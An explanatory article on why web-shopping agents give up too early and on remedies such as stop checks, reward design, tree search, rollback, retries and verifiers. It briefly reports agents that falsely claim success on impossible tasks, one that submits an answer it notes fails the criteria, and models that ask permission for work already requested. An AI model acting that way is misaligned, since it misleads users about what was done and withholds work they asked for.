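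OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised GPT-4.1's score on an internal version of SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". In this benchmark, agents fix reported problems in open-source software, so there are no web pages to scroll. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. If the model's published score of 55% includes the reminders, its score without them was about 46% (relative) or 35% (percentage points). OpenAI also found that prompting for explicit planning added 4%, but it gives no separate figure for persistence.

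The result may not carry over to shopping. The full coding prompt includes assurances that the model has everything it needs and that the problem "CAN DEFINITELY BE SOLVED WITHOUT THE INTERNET". A shopper can't promise the agent that a shop stocks the product. An agent that may end its turn only after solving the problem has no honest way to end an impossible task. It can loop until the budget runs out or falsely report success, as Kumar and colleagues' agent did on the impossible tasks that its gate missed.

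Early stopping didn't disappear with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) says that GPT-5.1 "may end prematurely without reaching a complete solution" on long tasks, and recommends telling the model to finish the work rather than stop at an analysis or a partial fix. OpenAI found that prompting could change this behaviour, but gives no figure for the improvement.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* comes closest to the problem of a product that isn't in view. It describes a common failure in which a model treats an empty or narrow search result as final. The suggested prompt tells the model to try one or two alternatives, such as different wording, broader filters or another source, before it reports that it found nothing and lists what it tried. When results span several pages, the model should keep track of which pages it has processed. OpenAI doesn't report how much these rules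 help.

The same guide describes how a fault in a developer's program can make a run stop early. GPT-5.4 can write a short progress message before it uses a tool, with a label that marks the message as commentary rather than the final answer. If the program drops these labels when it sends the conversation back to the model, a progress message can end up as the final answer. OpenAI advises developers to check for missing labels when a run ends on a progress message. A stronger instruction to keep going would not restore them.

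OpenAI's guide to its next model, *Using GPT-5.5*, also warns that giving the model more time to reason can lead to unnecessary searching if the prompt has weak stopping criteria. For ordinary questions, the guide suggests a "retrieval budget", in which the model starts with one broad search and searches again only if it still lacks something important or the user asked for full coverage. The guide adds that a lack of evidence "shouldn't automatically become a factual 'no'", which is the mistake an agent makes when it assumes an off-screen product is out of stock.

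OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests a prompt that tells the model to take any authorised next step instead of ending its turn. The exceptions are a significant change in the task's scope, a decision the user must make, an irreversible or destructive action, and being "concretely blocked". An agent that can't see an Add to Cart button might well count itself as blocked, so a developer would need to define what the agent must try before it can use that exception.

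Anthropic's guidance also treats early stopping as a current problem. *Prompting best practices* lists "finishing long tasks" among the topics that need specific advice for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and "early stopping in long agent prompts" for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* covers runs where the model stops before finishing the work or asks permission for work the user has already requested.

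An agent may also stop because it is running out of room in its context window. In its guide for the earlier Claude 4 models, Anthropic notes that Claude may try to wrap up as it approaches its context limit. If the program running the agent automatically compresses older text, Anthropic suggests telling the model this and instructing it not to stop early because of its token budget. This could matter for web agents, because long pages and repeated screenshots fill the context window quickly.

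An instruction that helps one model may do nothing for the next, or even make it worse. Anthropic warns that prompts written to make older models use tools more often can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too much. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The gain OpenAI measured with GPT-4.1 is therefore a poor guide to how the same sentence would affect a web agent running on a current model.

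### Asking again when the agent tries to stop

An instruction at the start of a prompt may have little influence 20 steps later. Shen and colleagues tested a later reminder. When the agent gave its final answer, their program kept the run open and sent a message beginning, "You just signaled task completion. Let's pause and think again". The agent could then confirm its answer or continue the task.

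The test of these extra checks used 62 WebArena tasks with a limit of 30 steps, and ran Gemma 3 12B without further training. The agent's ordinary prompt already told it to answer only after meeting every requirement, and to try alternatives when an action didn't work. The success rate was 23.8% with that prompt alone and at least 28% with the extra checks, so asking the agent at the right moment seems to have helped beyond what the standing instructions did.

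The gain is only about three tasks, and another sample of 62 could give a noticeably different result. Success rose on most sites as Shen and colleagues added second and third checks, but it fell on the map site. Questioning the agent repeatedly sometimes led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

After the first extra check, the agent changed its action about 25% of the time. In one run, the agent was supposed to change an address but stopped when it saw the desired address on the page. When asked again, it realised that it hadn't changed anything and went to the button for editing the address. In another run, it had given a driving time of about 30 minutes. When asked again, it reasoned that this was plausible in normal traffic and repeated the answer without looking at anything new.

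Shen and colleagues compared the stop check with two methods that use more computation on each step, and found that extra thinking was less useful than extra actions.

| Method | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check before stopping | Reconsiders its final answer and may continue | At least 28% |
| Longer thinking | Reconsiders each action one to four times before taking it | Levelled off at about 26% |
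| Voting | Proposes three, five or seven actions at each step and takes the most common | Smallest gain, at the highest cost |

With longer thinking, the agent changed its planned action only 15% of the time, and it mostly reordered parts of the task. Shen and colleagues explain the difference by noting that thinking reorganises information the agent already has, while another action can bring in more. For example, thinking longer about a screenshot won't reveal an off-screen button.

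The test doesn't show how many of the rescued runs involved giving up. The message refers to "task completion", which suits an agent that wrongly believes it has finished. The agent could end a run only by giving an answer, and Shen and colleagues didn't separate runs where it wrongly believed it had finished or answered too early from runs where it thought the task was impossible.

Some coding software goes further and blocks the agent from stopping. In Claude Code, a user can set up a "Stop hook", a check that runs when the agent tries to end its turn. According to Anthropic, the turn continues until the check passes or the hook has blocked the agent eight times in a row. Claude Code also has a /goal command, which uses a separate evaluator to check the work after every turn.

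For code, the check can be a set of tests. An online shop has no equivalent test to confirm that a product isn't there, so a check for web agents would have to assess how thoroughly the agent had searched.

### How rewards can make an agent stop early

Reinforcement learning can make an agent more or less persistent without any instruction in the prompt. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward usually depends on success, but it may also depend on how quickly the agent succeeded.

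Many training methods discount rewards, so a reward is worth less the later it arrives. If each step multiplies the value by 0.95, success ten steps from now is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of success now. An agent with a 60% chance of being right would then do about as well by answering at once as by searching for ten more steps and being certain.

A fixed penalty for each step can have a similar effect. If success is worth 1 and each step reduces the reward by 0.02, ten more steps are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. With no discount and no penalty, the agent loses nothing by continuing to search or by looping. These figures are illustrative, and the best values depend on the task.

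Training on demonstrations can also make an agent more likely to stop early. A person who knows a site usually takes a direct route, so the recording shows few failed searches and little of how to recover from them. The Scribe recordings described earlier left out scrolling. Shen and colleagues argue that an adaptable agent must be able to take more actions than an expert, because it has to discover what the expert already knows.

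A short step limit during training creates the same bias by filtering out longer examples. Shen and colleagues kept only successful runs and trained the model to imitate them. With a limit of five steps, a task that needs eight can't succeed, so every run the model learns from ends by the fifth step. The agent trained this way improved quickly at first, then got worse with more training.

With a longer limit of 20 steps, successful runs contained more wandering. Because the training method gave credit to every action in a successful run, the agent at first associated going back and trying random links with success. It learned slowly and needed several rounds of training to recover.

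### Training on gradually longer runs

Shen and colleagues therefore started with a short limit and raised it during training, a method they call Test-Time Interaction, or TTI. The idea is that the agent first learns to complete simple tasks efficiently, then learns to explore. They tried two schedules, where i is the number of the training round:

- additive limit = 10 + i, up to a maximum of 30
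- multiplicative limit = 10 × i, up to a maximum of 30

The multiplicative schedule reaches 30 steps in the third round, while the additive one reaches only 20 by the tenth. After ten rounds on WebArena, the agent trained with the multiplicative schedule completed 32.25% of the 62 test tasks, compared with 29.50% for the additive one, a difference of less than two tasks.

The larger tests are more informative. Shen and colleagues generated 128,000 training tasks for real websites, trained an agent on them, and tested it on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real sites such as Amazon and Allrecipes. They trained a second agent on 11,000 tasks they generated for the WebArena sites and tested it on all of WebArena.

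| Gemma 3 12B | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Trained with a limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Trained with a limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Trained with a limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

One agent was trained with a limit of 30 steps and another with a limit that rose from 10 to 30. Both ended with the same limit, but their results on WebVoyager differed by almost 20 percentage points, so the order of training mattered more than the final limit. On WebArena, training with a fixed limit of 10 produced most of the improvement over the untrained model. Raising the limit added 2.3 points, or about 19 tasks.

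During training with a fixed limit of ten, the agent's runs became steadily shorter. With a fixed limit of 30, they soon became much longer as the agent began to explore aimlessly. With the rising limit, they became shorter at first and then longer. As they lengthened, the agent went back to earlier pages and started new web searches more often, and its success rate rose.

One task was to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. The trained agent opened a recipe but couldn't close a pop-up. It tried another, which didn't list a temperature, then returned to the list and found one that met every condition. Earlier in training, it had kept retrying the first recipe it found.

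Persistence helped less where the right answer was easy to reach. On Amazon, the agent trained with a ten-step limit completed 74.1% of tasks, while the agent trained with the rising limit completed 48.3%. These percentages are rough because WebVoyager has only about 33 tasks per site. Shen and colleagues saw the rising-limit agent leave sites such as Amazon and GitHub to search with Bing when it could have used the site's own filters. In WebArena's shop, however, the rising-limit agent did better, completing 33.9% of tasks compared with 28.4%.

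Running longer also didn't guarantee that the agent would stop at a sensible point. In one task, the agent needed a GitHub project from 2022 and found one from 2021. It noted that the project didn't meet the criteria but submitted it anyway.

### When shorter runs are better

A trained agent may take fewer steps because it has stopped wandering, so a shorter run does not necessarily mean that it gave up sooner. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small Qwen models in five simulated environments. In BabyAI, where an agent moves around a grid, training on the easier tasks cut the average run from 10.76 turns to 4.19 and raised the model's score from 61.6 to 87.3.

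Their comparison of environments is more relevant to missing products. Training on SearchQA, a question-answering task with a search engine, raised the larger model's score in the simulated store WebShop from 28.6 to 47.1, without any training there. Xi and colleagues found that the trained agent had learned to write flexible queries, while the untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box.

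Training in BabyAI instead lowered the same model's WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe the agent came to depend on that list. A web agent trained where every option is visible may be poorly prepared to look for options that are out of view.

Xi and colleagues also had a language model sort the trained agents' errors into eight types. "Confirmation bias", in which an agent is confident of its answer and doesn't verify it, made up more than 10% of errors in every setting. Another type combines agents that stopped too soon with agents that never issued the stop command, so its share of errors can't show whether training made agents give up more often.

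### Rewarding new information

A reward can encourage an agent to look further without encouraging it to take more steps. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty of one-fortieth of the success reward whenever an action led to an observation the agent had already seen in that run. The agent is therefore penalised for repeating a failed action but not for opening a new page, whereas an ordinary per-step penalty would apply to both.

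The researchers trained two agents that differed only in whether they received this penalty. The setting was ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent looks for household objects and uses them. In rooms that neither agent had seen before, the results were:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited per run | 4.87 | 6.88 |
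| Runs in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

Looking for a butter knife in a simulated kitchen is much like looking for a product in a shop, because in both cases the agent has to move on from places it has already searched. The penalised agent also failed differently, usually running out of steps while still exploring rather than repeating itself. A larger step budget might help this agent, but it would have done little for one stuck in a loop.

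Dupty and colleagues report a success rate of 78.3% in WebShop, compared with 65.0% for an earlier training method called GiGPO. The average run was slightly shorter, at 5.18 steps instead of 5.53. This comparison is less clear than the one in ALFWorld, because the two agents also used different training algorithms. The share of repetitive steps fell only from 43.3% to 40.8%, so less repetition probably can't explain most of the gain. The model also had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might have had less to learn from the penalty.

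The penalty applies even when a web agent goes back to a list of results, which is often the right move, because the agent has already seen that page. The penalty is small enough that a successful search should still outweigh it. On a real site, a changing advertisement could make an old page count as new, because the method compares observations as exact text.

### A stop check for a product search

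These results suggest a simple check for an agent that wants to report that a shop doesn't have a product. Before accepting the stop, the program would ask four questions:

1. Has the agent reached the end of the page, and of any further pages of results?
2. Has it tried other wording?
3. Has it tried another route, such as a category menu?
4. Has it stated what it searched and what it found?

If any answer is no, the run continues. Suppose the task is to buy a hand-cranked coffee grinder. The agent searches for those words, sees four electric grinders on the screen and tries to stop. The check would make it take the following steps.

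| Check | What the agent does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| End of the results | Scrolls down and opens the second page | 24 products, including electric grinders and paper filters |
| Other wording | Searches for "manual coffee mill" | Three spare parts |
| Another route | Opens Kitchen, then Coffee, then Grinders | 11 grinders, one with a picture of a handle |

The agent opens the last product, confirms that it is hand-cranked and adds it to the cart. If all 11 grinders had been electric, the agent could have stopped, listed both searches and the category, and reported that it had found only electric models and parts. The user could then have suggested another term or tried another shop.

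The extra work takes about ten actions, including scrolling. That fits within a budget of 30 or 50 steps, but not if the agent has only five left. The program could run the check earlier, or let the agent report that its search was incomplete, since "I ran out of steps before checking the Grinders category" is more accurate than "this shop doesn't sell one".

With small changes, the same check works for a missing button. The agent would scroll to the end of the product page and look for other labels, such as "Add to Basket". It could also choose a size or colour, because some shops show the button only after the shopper has chosen one. It would then report what it had tried.

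The program should verify as much of this as it can from the scroll position, the search terms and the addresses of visited pages, because a model may just repeat that it has looked everywhere. It should also not count a trivially reworded search as a new one. Xi and colleagues describe an agent trained in ALFWorld that kept issuing nearly identical searches and getting the same answers. The program could accept a second search only if it brings up something new, much as Dupty and colleagues do in training. It would need an exception for a clearly different query that returns an empty page, since that is evidence that the product is missing.

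The check also needs a limit on how often it can refuse a stop, like the one in Claude Code. Without one, an agent looking for a product the shop has never sold would have to keep trying new searches until its budget ran out.

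## Is it better to backtrack or to start again?

When a web agent goes wrong, it can return to an earlier page in the same run or start the task again. Backtracking keeps the work done before the mistake, but the agent must notice the mistake and the program must be able to restore the earlier page. Starting again is simpler, but current models tend to fail the same tasks each time. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash three times on WebArena's shopping tasks. It completed 48% of the tasks in an average run, and only 54% in at least one of the three runs. New attempts help more when the agent can use what earlier ones discovered.

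An agent that stops because a button is just below the visible part of the page may not need to backtrack or start again. It is already on the right page, and going back would take it further from the button.

### Searching through pages

In July 2024, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, gave web agents a way to try several actions and return to the most promising page. They used best-first search, a standard method that always continues from the best-scoring option found so far. Before each decision, the program works through a queue of pages:

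1. It takes the page with the highest priority from the queue.
2. A model looks at the task and the screenshots so far and judges whether the agent has succeeded (1 point), is on the way (0.5) or has failed (0). The program asks 20 times and averages the answers.
3. The agent suggests a next action 20 times, and the program keeps the five most common suggestions.
4. The program carries out each of the five in the browser and adds the resulting pages to the queue. Each new page takes its priority from the score of the page before it.
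5. The program returns to the best page in the queue, which may be on a different route, and repeats the process.

The search ends when a page scores high enough or the program has scored its maximum number of pages. The agent then goes to the best page found. The program returns to a page by resetting the site and replaying the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already typed.

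One task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, the agent added the first, went back to the homepage and got lost. With search, it explored several routes, backed out of the ones that failed, and found the second product by typing a query.

| GPT-4o on VisualWebArena | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All 910 tasks, no search, up to 30 actions | 19.8% |
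| All 910 tasks, no search, up to 5 actions | 18.9% |
| All 910 tasks, search, up to 5 actions | 26.4% |
| 200-task subset, no search | 24.5% |
| 200-task subset, search budget of 5 pages | 32.0% |
| 200-task subset, search budget of 20 pages | 37.0% |
| 200-task subset, best of several complete runs | About 30% |

Raising the action limit from 5 to 30 increased the success rate by less than one percentage point, while search increased it by 7.5 points. Search also did better than starting again. When Koh and colleagues had the agent attempt each whole task several times and used the same scoring model to pick the best run, success levelled off near 30% after about seven runs. A search budget of 5 used roughly as much computation as five complete runs and reached 32.0%. Search solved only about four more tasks than repeated runs at that budget, but 14 more at the larger budget.

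These scores are now out of date, and Koh and colleagues don't report how many of the runs that search rescued would otherwise have ended with the agent giving up. Search can rescue such a run only if the agent suggests something better than stopping. If the model suggested scrolling 10% of the time, twenty suggestions would include at least one scroll about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), but the search would try it only if it were also among the five most common suggestions.

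### Letting the model decide when to go back

Best-first search can abandon a page that leads to the goal, because the page may show nothing useful at first and so get a low score. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, tried to avoid this with a method often called WebRollback. The agent follows one route, and after each action a model compares the old page with the new one and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it chooses which earlier step to return to and writes a short lesson for the next attempt.

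The instructions tell the model to go back only when it is sure that the page isn't promising and to try a few more steps first, such as scrolling down several times. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on live websites with a limit of 16 steps.

| Model and tasks | No rollback | Best-first search | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
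| Qwen2.5-72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o, 100-task sample | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

Rollback added two to six percentage points, while best-first search made three of the five results worse. With GPT-4o, best-first search switched pages seven times per task on average, and rollback did so half as often. The methods performed about equally with a limit of eight steps, which leaves little room for detours, and rollback pulled ahead as the limit rose.

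WebRollback can help an agent recover from opening the wrong page, but not from quitting on the right one, because the program ends the run as soon as the agent issues a stop action, before the second model can suggest scrolling. The agent's prompt includes a reminder to scroll, but also allows it to answer "N/A" if the task is impossible. Sending the stop action to the second model as well would fix the problem, much like Shen and colleagues' re-check, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this change.

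### What made tree search work better

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores from tree search with GPT-4o than Koh and colleagues, whose search completed 19.2% of WebArena tasks, up from 15.0% without search. The WebOperator agent completed 24.4% with 5 steps, 42.7% with 10, 48.4% with 15 and 54.6% with 20.

The rise from 24.4% to 54.6% doesn't measure what backtracking adds, because many WebArena tasks take more than five actions by any method, and Dihan and colleagues didn't run an ordinary agent at each of these action limits. Their test on a 155-task subset is more informative because it added the agent's parts one at a time.

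| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, one suggestion per step | 47.7% |
| Invalid actions filtered out, several varied suggestions per step | 54.8% |
| The same, with plain tree search | 51.6% |
| The same, with handling of irreversible actions and saved checkpoints | 51.6% |
| The same, with rules for choosing the next action | 58.7% |
| The same, with backtracking checked in a second tab | 60.0% |

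The whole system completed 19 more tasks than the ordinary agent. Better suggestions added 11 tasks before the agent could search. Adding plain tree search then reduced the total by five. The largest later gain, 11 tasks, came from the rules for choosing the next action.

Those rules affect when the agent gives up. The program keeps "stop" in the queue with the other suggestions and favours safe, reversible actions early in the run. It prioritises stopping only when the agent has a strong case for it. If an agent suggests stopping because it can't see a button, but also suggests scrolling, it may therefore have to scroll first. Dihan and colleagues added all the rules at once, so the gain from delaying stop actions alone is unknown.

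If a page is short enough, WebOperator gives the model all the text and doesn't let it scroll. On longer pages, the model receives only what is on the screen and can scroll for the rest.

Most of WebOperator's successful runs involved no backtracking. About 40% included at least one backtrack, and fewer than 3% included five or more.

### How much another attempt can add

If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

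P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p = 30% of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 66% of the time. But an average of 30% can hide large differences between tasks. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average is also 30%, but three attempts will complete only 47% of the tasks, and further attempts can't raise that above 50%.

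| Attempts | Every task at 30% | Half at 60%, half at 0% | Always the same 30% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 30% |

Each failure also makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task. In the half-and-half case, after three failures the agent probably can't do it, and a fourth attempt has less than a 4% chance of success.

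Real agents look more like the half-and-half case than the independent one. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen agent with a written memory five times on tasks from WebArena Lite. The table compares their result with those of Hajimiri and colleagues, who ran each model three times on the shop.

| Agent | Average run | At least one success | Expected if attempts were independent | Success every time |
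|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3 runs | 47.8% | 54.0% | 86% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 3 runs | 38.5% | 46.5% | 77% | 27.8% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B, 3 runs | 46.0% | 54.0% | 84% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B with AMBER, 5 runs | 48.8% | 61.4% | 96% | 35.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash failed the same 46% of shopping tasks in all three runs. Some of these tasks may have a wrong answer key, in which case retrying can't help. In other cases, the agent probably has a habit that makes it fail every time.

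Retrying may help more on desktop tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5 agent completed about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

Some outcomes depend on chance. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a set of tests on individual interface elements, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time. A plain retry can help with tasks like these.

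Starting again helps much less when the agent has a systematic habit of giving up. Suppose an agent quits in 90% of runs when the Add to Cart button is below the screen, and otherwise completes the task. At least one of three unaided attempts will succeed only 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Suppose instead that after the first failure the agent gets a note saying that it never scrolled, which cuts its chance of quitting to 30%. At least one of two attempts will then succeed 73% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.3). As this invented example illustrates, changing the agent's behaviour can help more than giving it another try.

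### What notes from earlier attempts add

Reflexion, a 2023 method, has an agent write down what went wrong and read those notes before it tries again. *ReGE* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Reflexion with newer methods on four benchmarks. The benchmark closest to web browsing is AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone.

Their own method starts with four ordinary attempts at the task. One model call receives the records of all four, but not which ones succeeded, and writes a plan that includes useful facts, steps that worked and mistakes to avoid. The agent then starts again from the beginning with this plan.

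| Method on AndroidWorld | GPT-5.6-luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Tokens compared with one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 53.8% | 61.4% | 1 |
| Best of four runs, chosen by a model | 57.9% | 64.9% | About 4 |
| Reflexion, up to three runs | 55.3% | 61.4% | 2.1–2.3 |
| New run with a plan from four earlier runs | 58.8% | 67.5% | About 5 |

Reflexion may have added little because the agent had to judge for itself whether it had failed. If it wrongly judged that it had finished, nothing would prompt it to try again.

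The plans helped most when some of the earlier attempts had succeeded and others had failed. On those tasks, a plan raised the success rate of a new run from 57.6% to 75.0% with GPT-5.6-luna and from 62.1% to 79.3% with Claude Sonnet 5. When all four earlier attempts had failed, a plan made little difference. The success rate went from 9.8% to 10.6% with GPT-5.6-luna and stayed at 8.6% with Claude Sonnet 5. If an agent quit at the first screen all four times, its records would contain little for a plan to build on.

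Failed attempts can still contain part of the answer. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent had to open a file in the Chrome browser, read five numbers from the page and multiply them. Tapping the file did nothing. In two of four attempts, the agent found that a long press opened a menu with an "Open with" option, but it reached the 22-step limit in all four. In the new run, with the same limit, it used that menu immediately and finished in 19 steps.

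More specific feedback can produce much better results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed agents up to five retries in their OSWorld tests. Some agents learned only that they had failed, while others received written feedback on what was wrong.

| Model on OSWorld | No retries | Told only that it had failed | Given written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
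| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

The feedback came from a model with access to the benchmark's scoring information, which showed what the agent was supposed to produce. A user could give similar help, but an agent working alone couldn't provide it for itself. Clearer instructions also helped a lot. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to make the success criteria explicit, GPT-5 completed 68.1% without any retries, more than it did with retries and no explanation.

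Notes can also mislead an agent. The same researchers extracted plans from earlier runs and gave them to the agents with the rewritten tasks. GPT-5's success rate rose to 71.0%, but Claude's fell from 73.1% to 71.3%. The researchers suspect that the model that wrote the feedback couldn't see some of Claude's changes because Claude tends to solve tasks with code.

A note also has to stay in memory until the agent needs it. Savadikar and colleagues studied agents that rewrite their whole memory at every step. One step after an error message appeared, it was still in every agent's memory, but it remained in only 25.6% of memories after two steps and 0.8% after five. In 15.4% of cases, the agent repeated the rejected action six or more times. When the program added each new note to the old ones and deleted nothing, this fell to 3.3%. For a product search, the program could keep a permanent record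 such as "searched for 'coffee grinder', read the first page only".

### Choosing the right run

Making several attempts helps only if someone can tell which one succeeded. In a benchmark, the scorer can do this afterwards, but an agent working for a shopper needs a verifier, a model or program that judges whether the task is complete.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, built a verifier called Behavior Judge. A model compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes what changed. A second model call compares the descriptions from all the runs and picks the best run. With ten runs per OSWorld task, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%. If ten runs could achieve at most the 78% from the reliability study, this was about half of the possible gain.

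Whether extra runs help can depend on the verifier. Behavior Judge raised the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini from 49.8% to 60.2%. A judge that rated each run separately on a one-to-five scale reached only 50.4% with the same number of runs. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) reports a wider spread, though on only 14 tasks. With ten runs to choose from, the best verifier raised the success rate from 22.9% to 45.5%, while GPT-5.2 as the verifier did slightly worse than a single run.

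Tree search depends on its scoring model in the same way. On Koh and colleagues' 200-task subset, search completed 28.5% of the tasks when the model judged each page once and 37.0% when the program averaged 20 judgments of each page. It completed 43.5% when the benchmark's own scorer replaced the model.

When agents habitually give up, agreement between their runs can mislead a verifier. If nine runs report that a shop doesn't sell a product and one finds it, a good verifier can check the product page and choose the run that found it. But if all ten looked only at the first screen and missed the product, a majority vote would confirm their mistake. The verifier should check which pages and search terms the runs covered, because repeating the same narrow search adds hardly any evidence.

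Using different models can make the attempts more varied. Behavior Judge scored 72.6% with five runs from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 69.9% with ten runs from GPT-5. Opus 4.5 also wrote the descriptions in the mixed setup, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

### What the extra attempts cost

An agent with a search budget of 20 can need up to 20 times as many model calls as an ordinary agent. Making several complete runs is also expensive. The GPT-5 agent in the Behavior Judge tests made about 35 model calls per task and took around 15 minutes, so ten runs would need about 350 calls before the judging began. The program can run them at the same time to shorten the wait, but the cost stays the same.

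Majority voting can use many more tokens while barely improving results. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent limited to one sample completed 86.9% of tasks in the GoBrowse benchmark. With a majority vote among 20 samples, it completed 87.8% and used about 21 times as many tokens.

A single run by a stronger model may be better value. Liang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6-luna, working from plans, with one unaided run of the more expensive GPT-5.6-sol. Averaged over parts of all four benchmarks, the two scored about the same (67.4% and 67.0%), and the cheaper model cost 28% as much, even counting its four earlier attempts. On the phone tasks, however, the stronger model completed 57.1% and the cheaper one 48.2%.

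Allowing a longer run can also beat more complex methods. Hajimiri and colleagues tested three systems that learn from earlier tasks on the same site, limiting them to 10 steps. A plain agent with 15 steps and a shortened version of the page text had the best average score with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it completed 47.8% of the shopping tasks, compared with 41.2–45.5% for the learning systems, and used fewer tokens. Those systems carried over lessons from other tasks, so notes about the same task may still help.

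When a button is not in view, scrolling once more is usually the quickest fix. If that fails, going back to the search results takes a few actions. A new run repeats everything from the homepage, so it makes most sense when the agent can no longer identify where it went wrong, or when it will try something different.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Search and retries are much riskier on a real website than on a benchmark, where researchers can restore their copy of a shop after every attempt. If an agent completed the chocolate-bar task ten times so that a verifier could choose the best run, the customer could end up with ten orders. Tree search has a similar problem, because it carries out several suggested actions to see what happens, and one of them could be "Place Order".

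Koh and colleagues suggest using a model to recognise actions that can't be undone and block them during the search. They point out that this is easier in tree search than when comparing complete runs, because a complete run has to carry out every action before anyone can judge it. Zhang and colleagues' rollback only reopens an earlier web address, so it can't cancel an order or delete a review.

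WebOperator checks whether an action is irreversible both before and after taking it. Beforehand, it treats pressing Enter and most button clicks as potentially irreversible, except for buttons with labels such as "back" or "search", and it tries safer actions first. Afterwards, it looks at what the browser sent to the site and counts the action as irreversible if a request submitted, changed or deleted data, but safe if it only fetched data. If the action was irreversible, the program discards all earlier pages from its search and continues from the current one.

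Only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first check changed anything permanently. The rest were false alarms, which can delay useful clicks. The second check is more accurate, but it runs after the agent has acted, for example by placing an order. It also can't tell a serious change from a trivial one. Clicking "Add to Cart" would probably count as irreversible, although the customer can easily remove the item.

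To return to an earlier page, WebOperator opens a second browser tab and repeats the necessary steps there. Before each step, it compares the page with a saved copy and stops if they differ. A failed attempt therefore leaves the original tab unchanged. On sites that change constantly, the comparison may fail every time, leaving the agent unable to go back.

Starting again on a real site has its own risks because changes from the first attempt may remain. If the agent added the chocolate bars to the cart and then quit, a second attempt that follows the same steps could order two packs. The agent should first check the cart and the order history. Liang and colleagues' tests avoided this problem because each new run began with a clean copy of the task.

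A safer design would separate searching from buying. Several runs could search the shop at the same time, as long as none of them could change the cart or submit an order. A verifier could then compare the products they found, and one run could make the purchase after the customer confirmed it.

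## When should an agent stop looking?

An agent should keep looking while the expected benefit of another look outweighs the effort. On a product page, the button is probably there and scrolling takes little effort, so the agent should nearly always scroll, and stop only after looking in several different places without finding it. Researchers have also built monitors that stop runs that are likely to fail. On shopping tasks, the best monitor saved 54.9% of the tokens but stopped about one in ten runs that would have succeeded. In long web searches, however, an agent's own uncertainty halfway through predicts failure only slightly better than chance.

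### The value of one more look

Let p be the probability that the target is in the place the agent would look next, and q the probability that the agent notices it if it is there. Let V be the value of finding it and c the cost of the look. The simplest rule is to look again while:

p × q × V > c

The cost covers model calls and the user's waiting time. The value, V, is what finding the target adds compared with stopping now. If an agent completes only 60% of orders after finding the button, V is 60% of what a completed order is worth.

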